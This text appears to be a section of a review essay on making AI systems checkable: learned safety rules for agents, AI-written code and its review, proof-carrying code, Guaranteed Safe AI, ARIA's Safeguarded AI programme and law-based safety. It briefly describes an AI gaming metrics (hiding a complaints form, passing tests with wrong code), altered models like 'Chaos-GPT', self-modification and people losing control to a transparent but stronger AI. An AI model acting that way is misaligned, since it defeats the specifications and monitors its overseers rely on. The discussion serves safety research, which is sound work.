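*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning program that repairs rules written by experts. The rules are meant to stop AI agents, which are language models that run code or control robots, from doing damage. People label records of the agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The program finds the records that the current rules get wrong, looks for the smallest combination of conditions that separates the missed dangers from the false alarms, edits the rules and tests them again.

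For example, a rule that blocks all network access stops nine safe scripts that only fetch software packages, so AutoSpec adds an exception for them. The rule also misses a script that reads stored passwords and contacts an outside computer by an indirect route, so AutoSpec adds a second rule for that combination.

Ma and colleagues score the rules with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are justified with the share of dangers caught. A perfect score is 1. On new code tasks, the learned rules scored 0.957. They raised no false alarms and missed about one unsafe run in 12. On new household-robot tasks, they scored only 0.842. A fifth of their alarms were false, and they missed one danger in nine.

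The paper's headline scores are higher, at 0.980 for code and 0.933 for robots. The experts' original rules scored 0.698 and 0.493. But the published error counts for robots imply that the test included all 52 unsafe cases in the dataset. AutoSpec had therefore probably learned from some of them, so 0.842 is the better guide to how its rules would do on new tasks.

Ten practitioners who had developed or deployed machine-learning systems then compared the rules with a language model that classified the same records. For each of four cases, they saw the record, the correct label and each method's explanation. They gave these average ratings out of 5:

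| | AutoSpec's rules | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 4.97 | 3.45 |
| Easy to improve | 4.83 | 2.73 |
| Trusted for real use | 4.80 | 2.77 |

The methods differed most in how easy they were to improve. Participants proposed exact edits to the rules, but doubted that rewording the language model's instructions would have only the intended effect. This is good evidence that a small set of rules feels easier to work with. It doesn't show that people can spot a bad rule, because the participants already knew the correct answer in every case.

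AutoSpec also depends on programmers, who wrote 16 to 24 conditions in advance for each kind of task, such as "near danger zone" and "carrying liquid". AutoSpec only learned how to combine them. It can't learn a rule about a danger that none of the conditions describes, although programmers can use the mistakes it fails to fix to see where they need a new condition. The robots also worked in a simulated house, and in a real one they would first need a way to recognise objects such as the stove.

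### Filling in missing knowledge

Language models can supply vocabulary as well. In *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2026) used Claude 4.5 to add to a knowledge base that had taken three decades to build and held about 9,000 concepts and 30,000 word senses. Their program read a short text about changing a fuse on a ship and flagged the words it couldn't interpret. Claude proposed nine dictionary entries and two new concepts. For example, it defined "holder" as a container used for holding and made "power panel" a new kind of device with a door and circuit breakers.

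All the proposals passed automatic checks that they fitted the existing concepts. The checks would have accepted a circuit breaker as part of a panel, because it is a physical object, but rejected an event. Nirenburg and colleagues haven't measured accuracy at scale, and one entry shows why they need to. Claude based "fuse" on the concept of a circuit breaker. An electrician can reset a circuit breaker but has to replace a blown fuse, and the text was about replacing one. A program that relied on this entry might try to reset the fuse instead.

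The long-term aim is for people to check rules instead of writing them. At one minute per rule, people could check a collection the size of Cyc's in 250 person-years, an eighth of the time it took to write Cyc's. This assumes that the checkers pay attention and know the subject of each rule.

Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano (2026), in *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation*, had a small language model, GPT-4o Mini, turn statements about driving into formal logic. They consider the translations faithful, but two of their examples change the meaning:

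- "Driver maintains control of the vehicle" became a rule that a car doesn't collide if it keeps a safe distance in front and behind and doesn't change lanes. A car can do all of this and still skid into a tree.
- "Sufficient distance from other vehicles to merge safely" became a rule that distances are safe if traffic isn't dense. The goal in this example was to merge into heavy traffic, where the rule says nothing about whether the distances are safe.

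Rehan and colleagues plan to check such rules with a separate verification program, but their trial covered only the writing of rules. A check for contradictions might pass both translations, since neither contradicts itself or the other. A person who compares each rule with the original sentence can see the mistake in a minute, which supports the first premise as long as someone makes the comparison.

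### Half a million lines in eleven days

In July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner reported that AI had ported 535,496 lines of code in 11 days under one engineer. The engineer would have had to read about 6,000 lines an hour, eight hours a day, to finish all of it in that time.

In 2006 SmartBear, which sells tools for code review, published a study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco. It recommended reading fewer than 500 lines an hour, because faster reviewers missed a significant share of the faults. At 500 lines an hour, Sumner's port would take more than six months of full-time reading, and the 100 million lines in Segerie and Gédéon's estimate would take 100 people a year. A large company could afford that, but this calculation, like the earlier one for rules, doesn't include the time needed to find faults that arise from combinations of lines.

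Careful reviewers miss faults too. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security weaknesses. None found all seven, and the more experienced reviewers weren't necessarily more effective. Reviewers can also miss faults that an author deliberately placed.

Programmers can get lost even in code that people wrote. Conjecture retells a former Oracle employee's story about the company's database, which had millions of lines of code and thousands of settings that affected one another in undocumented ways. Nobody understood the whole program, so each change meant running millions of tests, which took days. The anecdote is second-hand, but it describes programmers who could read each line of a system and still could manage it only by testing, as developers do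 with neural networks.

Good tests can partly make up for people not reading all the code. Segerie and Gédéon point to SQLite, a widely used database that has 590 lines of tests for every line of the program. A port is also unusually easy to test, because engineers can run the old and new programs on the same inputs and compare the results. They can't do this for a new program that decides which patients to admit, because it has no trustworthy older version.

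### Trusting the author or the reviewer

Because people can't read so much code, Segerie and Gédéon want language models to do some of the reviewing. They mainly considered using the model that wrote the code, and were unsure whether weaker reviewers would make the system less safe. But a model may miss the same problems when reviewing the code that it missed when writing it.

Suppose the writer makes a serious mistake in one change out of 1,000. An independent reviewer that misses a tenth of these mistakes would let through one bad change in 10,000. A reviewer that shares the writer's blind spots and misses nine-tenths of the mistakes would let through nine in 10,000, and its approvals would look the same as the independent reviewer's.

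Users of such a program would be trusting two learned systems, the one that wrote it and the one that reviewed it, more than any rules that a person had checked. This problem largely disappears where a proof is possible. Anyone can rerun the proof for the binary adder, so it doesn't matter that a network found the method. But most judgements about patients, borrowers or job applicants have no specification to prove a program against.

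When something goes wrong in readable code, people can find the line responsible and change it. Conjecture imagines that Facebook's recommendations run on ordinary code and somebody adds a line making users from an ethnic minority 10% less popular. A court could find the line and the person who wrote it. If one language model had written the line and another had approved it, the court could still find the line but would have to ask who decided to use the code without reading it.

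### Learned judgements written as code

Code written by a language model can also contain the model's biases. Suppose an employer asks a model for a program that ranks job applicants, and the program gives ten points for a degree and takes off five for each year out of work. The program doesn't use names, so swapping "Julia" for "Ben" can't change the score. This improves on asking a language model to judge each CV, because Karvonen and Marks found that the name affected those judgements.

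But the model still set the deduction of five points a year, which will count against women who stopped working to raise children. The program contains the number but not the reason for it, just as MYCIN's tetracycline rule left out the damage to teeth. An auditor who reads the line can object to it, unless the disadvantage is spread too thinly to notice, as it could be in the mortgage example.

Rules extracted faithfully from a learned system reproduce its biases, which can help people find them. If researchers in the 1990s had been able to extract rules from the pneumonia network, "asthma lowers the risk" might have been among them, and a doctor could have deleted it. But people may take the rules' high fidelity to the system as a sign that the rules are correct.

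Rules learned from labelled examples can reflect the labellers' habits. If reviewers reject every action involving an unfamiliar tool, AutoSpec may learn to block that tool, and the rule will look just like one based on a real danger.

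## Whether a checkable reasoner is also a safe one

A program can be unsafe even if people have read every rule in it, whoever wrote the rules, and found no mistake in its reasoning. Valid steps can still lead to a false conclusion, and a program that draws only true conclusions can still pursue something nobody wants. This counts against the fifth premise, which is that a program checked this way is safer than one people can't check.

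For example, a town council asks a planning program for the plan that will cause the fewest road accidents this winter. The program has three estimates:

- If the town grits the roads on cold nights, there will be 12 accidents.
- If it does nothing, there will be 40.
- If it closes every road from December to February, there will be none.

The program recommends closing the roads because its estimate for that option, zero accidents, is the lowest of the three. Anyone can follow the reasoning, and all three estimates may be accurate. But the council wanted people to travel safely, and the goal it typed in covers only accidents. With the roads closed, ambulances can't get through, and people die at home of heart attacks that a hospital could have treated.

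| Possible fault | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| A step doesn't follow | The program treats 12 as smaller than 0 | Check the trace |
| A premise is false | Gritting would really leave 25 accidents | Count the accidents |
| The goal is wrong | The council forgot about ambulances | Ask people what they need the roads for |

A councillor who read this plan would reject it at once, which is a good reason to want readable plans. She would find it harder to spot the problem in a 5,000-line plan that closed one bridge for repairs in November, moved the lorries to another depot in December, and had no line about closing every road. MIRI's warning about powerful systems that nobody understands wouldn't help her, because she could understand every line.

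### Checking by proof

If an argument is too long for a person to read, a proof checker can go through it instead. A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which either is an assumption or follows from earlier statements by one of a few fixed rules. The checker confirms this for each statement, and the check doesn't depend on what the statements mean.

Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) gives the example of MetaMath, a collection of formal mathematics whose proof checker is 300 lines of Python. A programmer working at the 500 lines an hour that SmartBear recommends for code review could read the checker in 36 minutes and then use it on proofs with millions of steps.

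Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. If a proof has 40 steps with two choices at each, there are about 1.1 trillion possible proofs to search, but checking the right one takes only 40 steps. If a mathematician can guess a useful halfway point, the search splits into two proofs of 20 steps, with about 2.1 million possibilities in total. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that language models will be good at guessing such halfway points.

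*Designing Decision-Making Systems to Help Trust Their Answers* compares this to an American tax return. A taxpayer has to submit her calculation as well as the amount she owes. She may search through much of the tax code for ways to lower her bill, but an auditor needs to check only the few rules her return uses. A record that makes an answer this easy to check is called a certificate, and the trace of a rule-based program can serve as one.

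An auditor can confirm that a tax calculation is correct without knowing whether the taxpayer declared all her income or whether the tax is fair. The same essay contains a joke set of rules for valuing AI start-ups. One rule adds $10 million ÷ (1 − *R*) to the valuation if the product has probability *R* of destroying humanity. A product with a 90% chance of doing so would add $100 million, and the certificate would correctly show that this figure follows from the rules.

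A certificate can also fail its check, which leaves the user without an answer. The program has time to try again when it is helping a mathematician, but not when it is controlling an aircraft in bad weather. Engineers can avoid this problem by proving in advance that a program is right for every input, as they can for column addition, but such a proof is usually much harder to find than a certificate for one answer.

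### Programs that carry their own proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro would use learned systems to produce software that people can trust without trusting the learned systems. Their plan has four steps:

1. Learned systems discover the algorithms and knowledge that a task needs.
2. People write the specification, with AI helping them to notice what they have left out.
3. AI writes a program to meet the specification.
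4. AI writes a proof that the program meets it, and a proof checker that no AI wrote confirms the proof.

The result is proof-carrying code, an idea the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. Tegmark and Omohundro also want computer chips that refuse to run any program without an acceptable proof. Under this plan, people only have to read the specification and the checker, which should both be far shorter than the program.

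The finished program will generally not be a neural network, because networks are too messy to prove things about. Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect this to reduce performance. They argue that networks are powerful because they are easy to train. Gradient descent shows which way to adjust each weight, whereas changing one character of a Python program usually doesn't show what to change next. Once trained, a network is only one way to carry out a calculation, and ordinary code could do it just as efficiently.

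The binary adder that Michaud and colleagues extracted from a network supports this view. But the argument holds only if what a network has learned can always be turned into code that someone can prove things about, and nobody has shown this for tasks such as recognising a handwritten 9. Tegmark and Omohundro also warn that an AI able to turn all its own knowledge into code might already have to be an AGI, in which case the method would arrive too late. They suggest having a second AI study the first one's weights instead.

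Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that proof is the only path to an AGI that people can be sure they control. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a program can never reach a bad state, a proof of this exists. If no proof exists, there must be a way to reach a bad state, and a sufficiently clever adversary may find it. This is correct, but people may fail to find a proof that exists, so their failure doesn't mean that an adversary will succeed. The argument also covers only bad states that somebody has defined. "Nobody can log in without a valid password" is fairly easy to define, and they suggest starting with requirements like that before attempting "don't drive humanity extinct".

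### Proving theorems and verifying software

AI became much better at finding proofs in the early 2020s. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI program proved 56.5% of MetaMath's theorems in 2020 and that one from Meta proved 82.6% in 2022.

When a proof checker accepts a proof, mathematicians don't have to trust the AI that wrote it. They still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the claim they care about, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. A program's specification needs the same check, and people are less likely to agree on what it should require.

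The best-known verified software is older than these programs. Programmers wrote seL4, the core of an operating system, together with a formal proof of its properties, which took an enormous amount of work. In HACMS, a project of the American military research agency DARPA, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a piloted helicopter. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) cites this as evidence that the approach works in principle, but adds that the effort required for proofs has scaled poorly with system size.

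She also thinks verification is falling behind, since nobody can yet verify software as fast as AI agents write it. By her account, AI agents now produce more in an hour than a team of programmers once did in several months. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of biology programs without help, a job that would have taken engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

### Guarantees about a model

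Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, extend checking by proof to systems that act in the world. They propose three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically what would happen if the AI took a given action;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable results;
- a verifier, which proves that the AI's actions meet the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that they won't.

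The AI can remain a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier can stop its unsafe proposals. If this works, a safe system doesn't need a readable reasoner. The readable parts would be the world model and the specification.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. For example, engineers formally verified that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars had no internal bugs, but a faulty transistor could still have ruined the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounted for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore have cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

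A similar gap exists on Earth. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. Dickson adds that a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine in front of her is the one the proof describes, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all.

He also thinks the world is too complicated to model well enough. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In his view, predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating whole bodies for years. One reader replied that the proposals require less. Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. An engineer could prove that a machine compares every order with a list of dangerous sequences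 and rejects any match, without simulating a single cell. The guarantee wouldn't cover a new virus whose sequence isn't on the list.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that a model can be true without being exact. For example, it might include only the fact that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Similarly, a self-driving car's model could assume only that a pedestrian may walk in any direction at up to 3 metres a second. A proof could then show that for the next two seconds the car will not come within 6 metres of where she is now, which is as far as she could walk in that time.

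This is a good reply, but in a crowded street the circles would overlap and the car might never move. If the engineers make the circles smaller, a pedestrian who starts running will leave hers, and the proof will no longer apply. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, because such a model would amount to an AGI.

They do give a formula that accounts for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for *n* steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. For a plan of 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if *ε* is one in a million, but only 37% if *ε* is one in a thousand. Engineers can estimate *ε* only by comparing the model with the world, so the guarantee still depends partly on measurements and tests.

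To limit the damage from a wrong model, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a simpler backup system if they differ. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* thought monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless" for anyone who really had a guarantee. That is unfair, because the guarantee holds only while the model is right, and the monitor helps to establish whether it is. However, the monitor prevents harm only if it detects the error in time, for example before a car reaches a running pedestrian.

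### What became of the programme

Dalrymple led Safeguarded AI, a British government programme to build such systems, at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 and originally included a large part for training specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he cancelled that part because the leading general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary skills.

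The programme moved the £18 million it had set aside for this training to open-source tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would also train their models with these tools. A model can learn to pass a set of tests without writing correct code, but it is much harder to get incorrect code past a proof checker that requires the code to be right in every case.

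Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that governments have become less likely to agree in time to require powerful AI to work through a verified gatekeeper. The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, now has cybersecurity as its first priority, and Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall as an early demonstration. Ammann still hopes to move on to power grids, medical devices and clinical trials.

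The change has brought the programme closer to what the critics recommended, but it doesn't prove them right, since it happened mainly because AI improved so quickly. Dickson expects formal verification to be useful for software that runs power plants and water treatment works. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also welcomes verified software built with AI's help, but says it can't replace other work on AI safety. He thinks people who used verified software instead of general AI couldn't compete with those who didn't.

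### Defining harm

A verifier can prove that closing the roads minimises accidents, so the council needs a better specification. Dalrymple and colleagues require a safety specification that a system can satisfy completely, which reduces the pressure to keep improving a score at the expense of everything else. The council could specify that there be at most 15 accidents and that an ambulance can reach every house within 20 minutes. Gritting the roads would satisfy both conditions and closing them would not, but only because someone thought to include ambulances in the specification.

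A general AI would need a broader requirement, such as never giving harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that this is hard to formalise. Whether advice causes harm can depend on almost any fact about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A ban on advice the AI itself believes is harmful would require a reliable way to find out what it believes.

Engineers can instead use something measurable that usually accompanies harm, but it may stop being a good indicator of harm once a system tries to reduce it. For example, a program that has to reduce the number of complaints could make the complaints form harder to find. This problem, known as Goodhart's law, gets worse as the system gets better at planning.

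Dickson raises the same difficulty for misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people if posted out of context. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would specify that an AI mustn't exploit human psychology. These critics have the stronger argument about general conduct. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the AI should do. That is a fair point about rival approaches, but it doesn't provide such a statement.

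They also suggest AI could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two versions disagree. Another option is to write the specification in logic and use neural networks to recognise concepts people can't define. If one of those networks recognises "harm", the proof will be only as reliable as that network's classifications.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that there are fundamental limits to specifying correct behaviour through software, data and rules. One of his arguments is that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This is a weaker obstacle than it sounds, because engineers routinely solve large NP-complete problems when they check chip designs. Even with infinitely fast computers, there would still be no agreed definition of harm.

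### Using the law

Societies already have a large body of written rules about harm. Johnston (2023), in *A Case for AI Safety via Law*, proposes that AI systems should obey the law as people do, and calls law a "white box" because anyone can read it. He thinks this is better than having AI learn values by watching people, who often behave inconsistently or dangerously. He wants AI to follow all the relevant statutes, contracts and court decisions, rather than a short fixed list like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. A core of basic values would take precedence when the detailed rules conflict with it.

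The proposal has strengths. Legislatures can change the law when values change, and courts can settle cases that nobody foresaw. In many countries an authority has a legal duty to keep public roads open, so the law might well have stopped the council's plan. Johnston also argues that an AI that set out to turn the Earth into paperclips would break laws on finance, competition and the environment long before it killed anyone, and that enforcers would have time to act.

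Johnston concedes that legal systems are often inconsistent, biased, slow and easy to exploit, and wants people to improve them before developing AI further. But even a perfect legal system would not be a formal specification. A law may require drivers to take reasonable care, and a judge decides after an accident whether a driver did, but a proof checker needs an exact definition of reasonable care before the car sets off.

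Johnston's proposal does not cover how an AI would apply the law, although he mentions rule-based reasoning and thinks language models are nearly able to interpret large bodies of law. If a language model interpreted the law, people could read the law but not the model's judgement about what it requires. Dalrymple and colleagues put this arrangement, in which a black-box AI interprets a specification written in ordinary language, at level 2 on a safety scale from 0 to 7.

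Enforcement is also uncertain. Fines and prison deter people who have something to lose, and an AI might not care about either. Tegmark and Omohundro would rely on hardware that can't run rule-breaking programs, but this works only for rules somebody has managed to formalise.

### Ease of change

Readable systems may be easier to change, for bad purposes as well as good. This objection is a reconstruction, but simple examples support it. Somebody could make Sweeney's ethics calculator favour killing by deleting the minus sign from its weight for a death. A general AI with readable code might also find a slow part of its own program and replace it with a faster one, which would help it find the next improvement. An AI that can't work out what its own weights do would have to improve itself by trying changes and retraining.

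Opaque systems aren't safe from misuse either. Tegmark and Omohundro describe how an anonymous hacker quickly altered an open-source language model to create "Chaos-GPT", whose goal was to "Destroy Humanity". The hacker didn't need to understand the model's weights to do this. It is harder to say which kind of system would improve itself faster, because nobody has built a readable general AI to compare with learned ones.

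Proofs could make changes to a program safer. If chips ran only programs with a valid proof, someone who deleted the minus sign would need a new proof, and the checker would reject the altered program if it broke the specification. An AI could still make itself faster if it proved that the new version met the same specification. Tegmark and Omohundro also propose that secure hardware enforce rules about who may change a specification, for example by requiring a vote. This protection depends on nearly every powerful computer having such chips, because anyone with an ordinary computer could run the altered program without a proof.

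### Transparent and powerful

Segerie and Gédéon think that a powerful autonomous agent could displace people whether or not it is transparent. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the advantage of greater intelligence in a conflict with a chess game between a grandmaster and a novice. The novice would lose even if the grandmaster explained every move as she made it.

People could also lose control without any conflict. Suppose the council gets a good specification, and for ten years the program's plans are safe and cheaper than anything the council's engineers suggest. The council stops hiring engineers. It can still read every plan, but nobody on the staff knows enough about roads to propose an alternative or to notice that the specification is out of date. Ammann lists a version of this among the programme's unsolved problems, asking how institutions can adopt such technology without people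 losing the means to keep those institutions working in their interests.
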